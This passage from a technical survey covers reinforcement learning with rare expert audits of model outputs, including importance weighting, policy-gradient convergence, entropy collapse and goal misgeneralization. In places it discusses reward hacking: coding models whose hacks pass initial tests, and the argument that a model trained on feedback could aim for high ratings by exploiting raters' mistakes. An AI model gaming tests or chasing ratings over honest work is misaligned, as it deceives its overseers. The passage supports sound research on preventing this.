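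An and colleagues call a solution stable if the average squared distance from it does not grow. With resampling, their conditions simplify to a learning rate of at most 2 for either valley. With weights, the limit is 2f/a, which is 4.5 for the worse valley and 0.33 for the better one. If the shortage comes from auditing a type of output with probability p, then f/a is p and the limit is 2p, or 0.02 when p = 0.01.

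A learning rate below the limit does not fully remove the problem. In a second example, with V-shaped valleys and a learning rate of 0.12, the weighted run still moved from the better valley to the worse one, while the resampled run stayed in the better one. Gradient noise is stronger in the better valley, where the rare, heavily weighted examples act. Over a long run, θ spends more time where the noise is weak.

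In the paper's experiments, resampling also did better than weighting with Adam. When a small network predicted which bank customers would open a deposit, the average score over ten runs was 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with weights and 0.928 with neither (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). In a test of value learning from another policy's data, the weighted estimates got worse as the two policies became more different, while the resampled ones barely changed.

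Resampling can make a model overfit rare data, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in machine translation experiments in *Upsample or Upweight?*. They trained models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of the gradient norm between batches was 2.25 with weights and 0.62 with resampling. Models learned faster with resampling, but eventually reached the same validation loss with either method. In a similar experiment with French, heavy repetition made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French. Li and colleagues therefore suggest repeating rare data heavily at first and then stopping.

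### Networks that can fit every example

When a model can't fit all its data, weights affect which examples it fits best, because they determine which errors add most to the loss. A large network may be able to fit every example without trading off errors on some against errors on others.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other, with nine random seeds each. Early in training, the networks assigned more test images to the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes over the data, the share of test images labeled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

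The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in random seed. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over its nine runs, which removes some randomness.

The result was similar when training used the Adam optimizer, when 5% of the training labels were flipped, and when BERT, a language model, learned to recognize paraphrases. But the effect can take a long time to fade. Trainers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, while the runs with the most extreme weights took more than 100 to settle.

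Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the examples did not correct this.

### Why the effect fades

The usual loss for classification is the logistic loss. With a weight w, an example contributes

w · log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the example's margin, which is positive if the network classifies it correctly and grows with the network's confidence. For a large margin, the example's push on the parameters is close to

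w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 100 ≈ 4.6. Once the network classifies every example correctly, it can always reduce the loss by scaling up all its scores, so the margins grow without limit and the fixed shift of 4.6 matters less and less.

Suppose a classifier has two training examples on a line, a rejected answer at −1 and an approved one at +1. Without weights, the boundary is at 0. If the approved answer has a weight of 100, the boundary moves to about −2.3/s, where s is the steepness of the classifier's score. The boundary is at −0.46 when s is 5 and −0.23 when s is 10, and it approaches 0 as s grows. The steepness grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps.

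Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove the general result for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some boundary separates the classes, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest examples. The distance from that solution shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the nearest examples are, not on how much weight they get in training.

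Repeating examples does not avoid this problem. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2021) points out that giving an example a weight of 100 is equivalent to including 100 copies of it, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary. Resampling makes training more stable, but its effect on the final classifier also fades, and only new examples can move the boundary permanently.

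A similar result holds for the squared error that critics use. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) consider linear models with more parameters than examples. Each gradient step is a linear combination of the examples' inputs, and if those inputs are linearly independent, such steps can reach only one solution that fits every example exactly. Training therefore reaches the same solution whatever the weights, although they change the path it takes. The proof extends to very wide networks, and to weights that change during training as long as the weights converge to positive values. It assumes unlimited training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks may not behave like very wide ones.

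### Early stopping, regularization and other losses

Weights still influence what a network learns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, training ends at the same solution with or without weights, but without them the network learns to distinguish the common classes sooner than the rare ones by a factor of √R, where R is the ratio of class sizes.

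*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) also finds that weights change the speed of training but not its limit when the classes are separable. Larger weights on the hardest examples speed up training. On the part of the data that a linear model can't separate, the paper finds that weights have a permanent effect. Its bound on test error depends on the weights when training stops after finitely many steps, so weights can improve generalization even if their effect would eventually vanish.

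L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserves some of the effect by stopping the margins from growing. In the two-answer example, a penalty that held the steepness at 5 would keep the boundary near −0.46. Byrd and Lipton object that the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and that there is no principled way to choose that strength. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated both findings.

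Zhai and colleagues prove that if the regularized model still fits the training data with an error below ε, its predictions differ from those of plain unweighted training by at most about √ε under squared error. A weak penalty is therefore not enough to give the weights a real influence, and the trainer has to accept a visibly worse fit.

Wang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss and replace it with a polynomial one, such as 1/m for large margins m. Multiplying 1/m by a weight is no longer equivalent to a fixed shift in the margin, so the weight's effect lasts. In the two-answer example, the boundary would settle at about −0.65 however long training continued. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) likewise prove in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary for a large family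 of losses that fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

The table shows the test accuracy Wang and colleagues reported on two image tasks with unbalanced training data and balanced test data. "Larger weights" means the usual weights raised to the power of 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces. Except in the last column, training continued after the networks had fitted every example.

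| Task and loss | No weights | Usual weights | Larger weights | Usual weights, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, logistic | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% | 62.5% |
| Cats and dogs, polynomial | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Faces, logistic | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Faces, polynomial | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Weights helped with the polynomial loss but not with the logistic loss. Even so, on cats and dogs, the polynomial loss with the usual weights only matched the logistic loss without weights. Early stopping helped at least as much as changing the loss, and much more on faces.

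The polynomial loss also doesn't restore the original guarantee. In the two-answer example, a weight of 100 makes one margin 4.6 (the cube root of 100) times the other. In Wang and colleagues' theory for unbalanced classes, the weight that gives the best classifier is therefore the cube of the weight that makes the average loss unbiased.

### Reward models, critics and stored outputs

Reward models are the clearest case where this matters for audits. A trainer might fit one to a few thousand expert verdicts, dividing each verdict's loss by its audit probability p. If training continues until the model fits every verdict, the correction for unequal audit probabilities fades. The model's predictions for unaudited outputs then depend on which outputs the expert audited, and only slightly on p.

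Some developers already stop training early for other reasons. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, found that its reward model memorized its data and that performance collapsed on a second pass. The developers therefore made only one pass through the roughly 4 million samples in the first stage of training. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that fully minimizing the usual loss on a limited set of comparisons can give a reward model with a large error on new ones. Stopping before the loss is fully minimized also preserves more of the weights' effect.

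Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples, often goes further. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating long reasoning examples improved results until the model predicted nearly every token of them correctly. The weights may still have some effect at that point, since Byrd and Lipton's networks began to converge only long after they had fitted the training data perfectly. Many more passes would increase the risk that the weights lose their effect.

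The trainer can put the factor 1/p in the critic's target or use it to weight the loss. If it is in the target, a critic that repeatedly sees the same outputs can memorize 100 for the audited ones and 0 for the rest, instead of learning the average of 1. If the critic trains only on audited outputs, with the verdict as the target and 1/p as the weight, the targets are small, but the weights can lose their effect. Using fresh outputs on each pass prevents both problems, because the critic can't memorize the verdict on an output it hasn't seen.

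The effect is weak in policy-gradient training that uses each output once, because the program moves on to new outputs before it can fit the old ones. PPO makes only a few passes over each batch, compared with hundreds in these experiments.

The problem returns if the trainer stores audited outputs and trains the policy to imitate the good ones, each with a weight of 1/p. If every prompt has one stored output, the weights can lose their effect, because the policy can raise the probability of every output toward 1 whatever its weight. The weights still matter when a prompt has several stored outputs, because their probabilities can't all approach 1. If two outputs for the same prompt have weights of 100 and 10, the best fit gives them probabilities of 100/110 and 10/110, or 91% and 9%, however long training continues.

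## When the expected gradient is right and training still goes wrong

Training can still fail even if a trainer avoids every bias described so far and the average update equals the gradient under full auditing. Each update changes which outputs the policy produces next, and an expert can audit only the outputs it produces.

### Rare behaviors change slowly

A softmax policy gives each possible output y a score θ(y) and makes its probability π(y) proportional to e^θ(y). As Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, the gradient for one score is

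∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − J),

where J is the policy's average reward. An output worth 1 more than average therefore has a gradient of 0.1 if the policy produces it 10% of the time, but only 0.001 if the policy produces it 0.1% of the time. Full auditing would not change this.

The table shows what happens to the better of two outputs when it starts rare. The second column assumes batches of 512 and p = 0.01. The last column is calculated for plain gradient ascent, with a learning rate that takes the better output from 10% to 50% of all outputs in 100 steps.

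| Starting share | Average steps between audits of it | Steps to reach half of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 100 |
| 1% | 20 | 810 |
| 0.1% | 195 | 7,600 |
| 0.01% | 1,950 | 75,000 |

A KL penalty helps little, because its effect on a behavior also weakens as the behavior becomes rarer. Bad behaviors also become harder to remove as they become rarer, which matters if a single failure can be very harmful. In a language model, outputs share parameters, so training on other outputs can make a rare behavior more common or even rarer.

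### The race between audits and a dense reward

Suppose a coding model sometimes warns the user that the tests are faulty. The automatic score is 0 for a warning and 1 for an ordinary answer, but the expert adds 3 to a warning's score, so the true values are 3 and 1. The model currently warns the user in 1% of its outputs.

In a one-parameter policy, a batch without an audited warning has an average gradient of −0.0099, which makes warnings rarer. An audited warning has a recorded bonus of 300 and adds 300 · 0.99/512 = 0.58 to its batch's gradient. About one batch in 20 contains one, so the average over all batches is +0.0198, the correct value. The policy keeps producing warnings if the audits happen before training on the automatic score has eliminated them.

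With plain gradient ascent, as warnings become rarer, the push against them weakens at the same rate as audits become less frequent. At a learning rate of 1, the expert audits about 3.5 warnings on average in the time the automatic score alone would take to halve the share of warnings, whether that share starts at 1% or 0.001%. At a learning rate of 10, the average falls to 0.35.

Some update rules instead reduce the odds of a warning by a constant factor at every step. If warnings start at a 1% share and their odds fall by about 10% per step, the expected number of future audited warnings is only 0.54, and there is a 58% chance that the expert never audits another one. If the odds fall by 1% per step, this chance is 0.6%.

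Language-model experiments give a rough idea of how fast policies narrow by measuring entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many choices and zero when it always makes the same one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models and found that entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training run. Over 200 steps with batches of 512 and p = 0.01, an expert would audit a behavior about 10 times if its share stayed at 1%, and about 4 times if its share fell steadily from 1% to 0.1%. The comparison is loose because entropy doesn't show how the share of any particular behavior changes.

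### Unbiased updates that settle on the wrong action

Natural policy gradient is unbiased and can reduce a probability by a constant factor per step. It rescales the gradient according to how much each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy with learning rate η, it adds η·r(y)/π(y) to the score of the sampled output y. Dividing by π(y), like dividing by p for audits, keeps the average addition at η·r(y), however rare the output is.

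Mei and colleagues prove that natural gradient approaches the best policy exponentially fast when it uses the exact average gradient. When it uses only samples and all rewards are positive, it has a nonzero probability of settling permanently on any action, including the worst, because each time an action is sampled, it becomes more likely to be sampled again.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two actions worth 1 and 0. Its baseline of −1 has the same effect as adding 1 to both rewards, so even the wrong action gets a positive reward. The average update moves the policy's parameter toward the right action by the same amount at every step.

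With a step size of 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, one wrong choice lowers the chance of the right action from 50% to 27%, and five in a row lower it to 3.4%. Multiplying the probabilities of choosing wrongly at every step gives a 24% chance that the policy never tries the right action. If it did try the right action after those five choices, the correction would be very large, and such corrections keep the expected gradient right. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, Chung and colleagues found that the share of runs that settled on the wrong action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

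Mei and colleagues explain the difference between methods with the committal rate, which measures how fast an action's probability would approach 1 if the program sampled only that action forever. With plain softmax gradient, the combined probability of all other actions falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the policy is certain to try another action eventually. With natural gradient, the combined probability falls exponentially and its sum is finite, so the policy may never try another action.

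They also prove that a method with no outside information about which action is best can't both be certain to find it and converge faster than 1/t. They think this helps explain why PPO, which many researchers consider a relative of natural gradient, gives such different results with different random seeds. One remedy is to train several policies and keep the best. If each run fails 22% of the time, three independent runs all fail about 1% of the time. If audits are rare, the trainer would also need enough verdicts to tell which run is best.

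The 2021 proofs assume that each action always earns the same reward, which spot-checked rewards do not satisfy. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) removed this assumption for plain softmax gradient, proving that the method reaches the best action with a small enough constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant learning rate, provided that rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward. Spot-checked rewards can meet both conditions, since no recorded reward exceeds the largest verdict divided by p.

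This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training. In the 2025 paper's simulations with four actions, all ten runs succeeded at learning rates of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one of ten runs was still stuck at a rate of 100, and three of ten at a rate of 1,000. Dividing a verdict by p = 0.01 enlarges its step as much as multiplying the learning rate by 100, though averaging over a large batch shrinks the step again.

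The guarantees also assume that the policy has a separate score for each action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends them to policies that compute scores from shared features, under certain conditions. Language models are far more complicated than either kind of policy.

### Equal noise, different outcomes

An independent baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but Chung and colleagues show that it can determine which policy training ends with. They used natural gradient on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose them 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. They calculated the baseline that minimizes the gradient's variance, then tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which give equal variance.

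With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best action. Some runs with the lower baseline, and some with the least noisy one, settled on the action worth 0.7. Subtracting a low baseline leaves most rewards positive, so the policy repeats whatever it has just tried, while subtracting a high one leaves most rewards negative, so the policy tries something else. Chung and colleagues prove that any baseline between the best and second-best rewards, here between 0.7 and 1, leads to the best action with certainty. But Mei and colleagues point out that a baseline above the best reward can keep the policy from ever settling on an action.

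*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) concludes that using the policy's current average reward as the baseline makes natural gradient converge by making the updates less aggressive, even though the variance stays unbounded.

This suggests that the expert's scale matters in audits even though it does not change the expected gradient. An audit scored from 0 to 1 can only reinforce the output that the policy happened to produce, while one scored from −1 to 0 can only discourage it. With the second scale, the policy is less likely to settle early on a mediocre answer. This is an inference from the bandit results, since neither paper tested audits.

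Chung and colleagues propose sampling from a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and using probability ratios to correct for the difference between the two policies. Raising the audit probability can't replace this, because even an expert who checks every output can't reward one that the policy no longer produces.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy rose as entropy fell, and that a simple formula fitted the relation:

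R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The score can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when the entropy is zero. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

They also derived what drives the fall. For a small step, the change in entropy is roughly proportional to

−Cov( log π(y), A(y) ),

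where A is the advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely outputs tend to have high advantages. Rewarding what the policy already does narrows it. Rewarding a rare output or penalizing a common one broadens it. In their experiments the covariance was mostly positive, so entropy kept falling.

The formula is linear in the advantage, so unbiased audits affect the timing of this first-order change but not its average. In the mixed case, most batches narrow the policy toward whatever the dense reward favors, and only the occasional audited penalty on a common shortcut broadens it again. Cui and colleagues scored every output, so they did not observe this pattern.

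Their two remedies act on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, as reported in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the methods.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
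| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Both remedies could interfere with audits. If the program keeps the factor 1/p, then at p = 0.01 an audited output's advantage is about a hundred times larger than those of other outputs, and the covariances of its tokens are larger by about the same factor. Clip-Cov would therefore tend to discard the likely tokens of outputs with good verdicts and the unlikely tokens of outputs with bad verdicts.

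Other researchers dispute that better scores require lower entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that kept entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on a competition benchmark still rose and ended higher than without the bonus. Across tests, the correlation between entropy and average score ranged from −0.89 on programming to +0.63 on instruction following. Chen and colleagues also concluded that lower entropy alone, which clipping can cause, doesn't improve results.

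*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods over long runs and found no consistent link between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model answered 71% of MATH-500 problems correctly. Accuracy in a Clip-Cov run with a model of the same size fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit. Nearly all of them failed, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, also reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

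The speed of collapse also depends on how the trainer uses each batch. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that taking more gradient steps per batch made entropy fall much faster and generally lowered test scores, while larger batches and groups had little effect on entropy. Larger batches may help more when audits are rare than they did in those experiments, because they give the expert more outputs to audit before each step.

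Some newer remedies change the weights of good and bad outputs. Jin and colleagues adjust the weight of tokens with positive advantages, and *EntroPIC* (2025) continually adjusts the weights of both good and bad outputs to hold entropy at a target. These methods can bias the expert's average verdict. Suppose a type of output gets a verdict of 1 in 60% of audits and −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.2. Halving the weight of good verdicts changes the average to −0.1, so training discourages that type of output.

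### Losing answers that are equally good

A policy can also lose useful variety without any sampling noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes under the exact softmax gradient:

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = π₁·A₁ − π₂·A₂.

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the probability of the more common one grows by a larger factor. For example, a policy might produce two perfect answers 20% and 10% of the time and worthless ones otherwise. By the time the worthless answers have fallen to 1%, the policy produces the perfect ones 92.5% and 6.5% of the time, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1.

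This effect requires some worse outcome for the good ones to displace, and it slows as that outcome disappears. Sinha and colleagues argue that it happens even if all rewards are equal, but all advantages are then zero, so their formula gives no change.

One proposal is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in its group, which moves training toward a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised the share of valid solutions found from 16% to 44% on one reasoning task, from 32% to 90% on a second and from 10% to 61% on a third. A program checked every answer in these experiments.

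The method would be hard to combine with rare audits. When a group contains only one nonzero reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the new factor along with 1/p. The method also changes the goal, because it keeps an answer with reward 0.5 at half the frequency of an answer with reward 1, even if the better answer is always available.

A policy that stops giving one of two equally good answers keeps the same expected reward, so no correction to the expected gradient would prevent this. The policy will earn less reward, however, if conditions change and the abandoned answer becomes the better one.

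### The gap between reward and what a network learns

Even a policy that earns the highest possible reward in training may have learned the wrong rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

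The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. It also happened when the goal had no fixed location. When agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time.

The reward was correct in every training episode, and "reach the coin" and "go right" produced the same behavior in training. Audits would have given both the same verdicts, so more audits or more accurate ones would not have helped. More varied training did help. Agents ignored the coin much less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the main result and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

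An agent's success rate can hide its failure to learn the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a simple program that kept moving right and jumping, without looking for the coin, got it in 55.5%.

Audits should include situations in which plausible rules lead to different outputs. If 2% of outputs come from such situations, an expert who audits 1% of each batch of 512 outputs sees one about every ten training steps. If these situations never occur in training, random audits can't reveal which rule the model has learned.

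In a related 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that policy-gradient training does not require the trained network to represent reward or aim for it. Reward is a number that the training program uses to make some actions more likely in some situations. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training may strengthen habits involving trash and bins rather than a desire for reward. The CoinRun agents fit this account, since rewards for coins taught them to move right.

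One reply to Turner's argument is that some systems are designed to aim at reward, such as those that predict the reward of several plans and choose the highest. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods without such planning, but a large network might learn to plan internally. Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a capable model trained on human feedback could learn to make high ratings its goal. Such a model would receive more reward than an honest one wherever the raters make predictable mistakes.

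The CoinRun results don't settle this disagreement, because those agents were small and had little chance to learn about their own training. A model whose goal is careful work and a model whose goal is good verdicts can produce identical outputs in training, so an expert who sees only the outputs would give both the same verdicts.

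## Training procedures that keep the average right

The average stays exactly right only if every step between the expert's verdict and the parameter update is linear in the recorded reward. A trainer can build such a procedure from standard parts, but its main drawback is noise.

### A complete procedure

Before training, the trainer fixes the audit probability p, the number of prompts N in a batch, the group size G, the learning rate η and a constant c that brings rewards to a convenient scale. The program then repeats these steps:

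1. Sample G outputs for each of N prompts from the current policy.
2. Once the outputs are complete, select each one for an audit with probability p, and wait for the verdicts.
3. Give every output the reward R = (d + A·v/p)/c, where d is the dense reward, v is the verdict, and A is 1 if the expert audited the output and 0 if not. In the audit-only case, d is 0.
4. Subtract the average reward of the other G − 1 outputs for the same prompt.
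5. Multiply each result by the output's ∇log π, summed over all its tokens. Add up the products and divide by N·G.
6. Add η times this gradient to the parameters, without clipping it or using an adaptive optimizer.
7. Discard the batch and return to step 1.

At each update, the parameters change on average by η/c times the gradient under full auditing. To include a KL penalty with a fixed weight β, the trainer subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) from d.

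The denominator in step 5 is the same for every batch. Dividing by the number of tokens in the batch instead would make the update a ratio of two random quantities. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) also uses this fixed denominator.

### The leave-one-out baseline

Step 4 is the leave-one-out baseline, and policy-gradient training that uses it is called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models, crediting a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. The baseline needs no value network, but the policy has to generate several outputs per prompt.

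An independent baseline adds no bias, because ∇log π averages to zero. The same holds when the baseline for output i contains the spot-checked reward R_j of another output j. With the outputs fixed, averaging over audits replaces R_j with the reward r(y_j) that full auditing would give. The policy samples the two outputs independently, so

E[ r(y_j)·∇log π(y_i) ] = E[ r(y_j) ] · E[ ∇log π(y_i) ] = E[ r(y_j) ] · 0 = 0.

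The proof never uses independence between audits, so the expert can audit outputs in clusters.

The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives an equivalent form that is easier to program. This form subtracts the mean of all G rewards and divides the group's sum by G − 1 instead of G. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses it.

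A pipeline that uses RLOO can still introduce bias elsewhere. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a trainer can combine RLOO's advantage estimates with PPO's clipping. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) combines them with a fixed KL weight, which is harmless, and with clipped probability ratios for whole outputs, which can add bias.

### The cost in noise and speed

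The table shows the noise in one batch for the shortcut example, with 64 prompts and groups of 8. The correct gradient is −0.375, and c is 1.

| Audit probability | Standard deviation of the batch gradient | Batches needed to reduce it to a tenth of the correct gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 79 |
| 0.001 | 1.06 | 790 |

The procedure is also slow. It makes one update per batch, whereas PPO makes several, and the processors may sit idle while they wait for the expert's verdicts. If the verdicts take a day, the policy changes only once a day. Using plain gradient descent is less of an obstacle, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that, with a much higher learning rate, it roughly matches AdamW in reinforcement learning.

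The trainer can remove some of the noise by subtracting a reference value b from the verdict before dividing by p. The audited part of the reward becomes A·(v − b)/p, which averages v − b, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient. In the shortcut example, the verdicts are −2 and 0. With b = −1, an audited shortcut receives −99 and audited careful work receives 100.5. The true difference is still 1.5, but the standard deviation at p = 0.01 falls from 0.33 to 0.24, which halves the number of batches needed.

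The gain is larger when most verdicts agree. If nine verdicts in ten are 1 and the rest are 0, setting b to 0.9 cuts the average squared reward from 90 to 9 at p = 0.01. The average verdict from earlier batches is a suitable b because it does not depend on the current output.

### Training only on audited outputs

In the audit-only case, the trainer can avoid large rewards altogether by ignoring unaudited outputs. If the expert audits n outputs in a batch, the gradient is

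(1/n) · Σ (v − b)·∇log π(y),

where the sum covers only the audited outputs. When every output has the same audit probability, these outputs are a fair sample of what the policy writes. The average gradient for any n above zero is therefore exactly ∇V, where V is the expected verdict. Dividing by n is safe here, even though it is random, because all the weights are equal.

Training only on the audited outputs is ordinary reinforcement learning with small batches. With n audited outputs, normalization, clipping and Adam behave as they would if a program had scored every output in a batch of n, and no reward is a hundred times larger than the others. Unaudited outputs don't affect the update, so the policy can skip generating them unless it is already producing them for users.

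If audit probabilities differ, the trainer still needs weights, but they can all be 1 or less. For example, if the expert audits long answers with probability 0.1 and short ones with probability 0.01, weights of 0.1 and 1 make each long answer count as much on average as each short one. The program then has to divide by a fixed number instead of n.

The mixed case is different. If the dense reward covers all outputs and verdicts have no factor of 1/p, the expected gradient is

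∇D + p·∇V,

where D is the expected dense reward. At p = 0.01, the shortcut is then worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and training favors it over careful work, which is worth 0.5.

Li and colleagues observed this failure on LeetCode problems, using a stricter automatic check in place of an expert. A hack that passed the initial tests earned 3.5, an ordinary failure earned 0.5, and a caught hack earned −2.5, without weighting. When the stricter check was applied to a random third of passing outputs, a hack earned about 3.5 − 0.33·6 = 1.5 on average, still more than an ordinary failure. In the last ten of 40 steps, between 46% and 56% of outputs were hacks, compared with 53% without checks.

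A trainer can avoid the factor by also restricting the dense reward to audited outputs. This gives the right expected gradient but discards the dense scores for all other outputs.

### Auditing every output for a prompt

An expert can also audit whole groups, choosing each prompt with probability q and judging all of its outputs. This makes comparisons within the group complete. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, show why that matters. If u stands for an output's ∇log π, the leave-one-out gradient equals the average, over all pairs of outputs in the group, of

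½ · (r_i − r_j) · (u_i − u_j).

Each pair gives the correct gradient on average, but only if both rewards are available. If each output is audited independently with probability p = 0.01, the expert judges both outputs in about one pair in 10,000, so an unbiased estimate built from those pairs would need to weight each one by 10,000. If whole groups are audited together at the same rate, the expert judges both outputs in about one pair in 100, and the weight is only 100.

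In the audit-only case, if whole groups are audited together, even GRPO's division by the standard deviation works as it would under full auditing. Audited groups contain only real verdicts, and unaudited groups contribute no gradient. The average update is therefore q times the fully audited one, including any distortion that GRPO would cause anyway.

The mixed case again needs a factor. Li and colleagues tested a correction from a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman that applies the factor after normalization. Let a_d be an output's normalized advantage under the dense reward alone and a_f its normalized advantage after a full audit of the group. The program uses

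a_d + (Z/q)·(a_f − a_d),

where Z is 1 if the expert audits the group and 0 if not. The average is a_f, because the random choice enters linearly. In a shortcut group with four answers of each kind, a_d is +1 for shortcuts and a_f is −1. With q = 0.01, shortcuts receive +1 in unaudited groups and 1 − 200 = −199 in audited ones, for an average of −1. Normalizing a second time would bring back the bias.

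Auditing whole groups makes the number of audited outputs vary more from batch to batch. In a batch of 64 groups with q = 0.01, there is a 53% chance that the expert audits nothing, compared with 0.6% when the expert selects each of 512 outputs independently at the same rate.

### Fixed counts and accumulated gradients

The program can guarantee audits in every batch by choosing exactly n of the B outputs at random. Each output's audit probability is then n/B. The audits are no longer independent, but this doesn't affect the average. In the shortcut example, with 5 audits in a batch of 512, about 3% of batches contain no audited shortcut, compared with 8% under independent audits at p = 0.01.

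Trainers can also keep the policy fixed and add up gradients from several batches before updating it. If the number of batches is set in advance, this is the same as using one larger batch. It reduces the bias from operations on the combined gradient, such as clipping. In the earlier gradient-clipping example with p = 0.001, accumulating eight batches of 512 shortcuts changes the average clipped gradient from +0.20 to −0.61, closer to the correct value of −1. Accumulation doesn't reduce the bias from capping individual rewards or from division within groups.

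The program can also continue until it has n audits. It should then average the dense part over all M outputs and the audited part over the n audits:

(1/M) · Σ d·∇log π + (1/n) · Σ v·∇log π.

When p is the same for every output, this equals ∇D + ∇V on average. The formula contains no 1/p, but it gives each audited verdict M/n times the weight of a dense score, and M/n is approximately 1/p.

With this stopping rule, dividing v/p by the number of outputs would make the audited part too large on average. When p is 0.01, it would be 4.7 times too large if the program stops after the first audit, and about 1.1 times too large if it stops after the tenth.

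The stopping rule also must not depend on the verdicts. Suppose half the outputs are shortcuts and the program stops as soon as the expert finds one. On average, shortcuts then make up 69% of the audited outputs instead of half.

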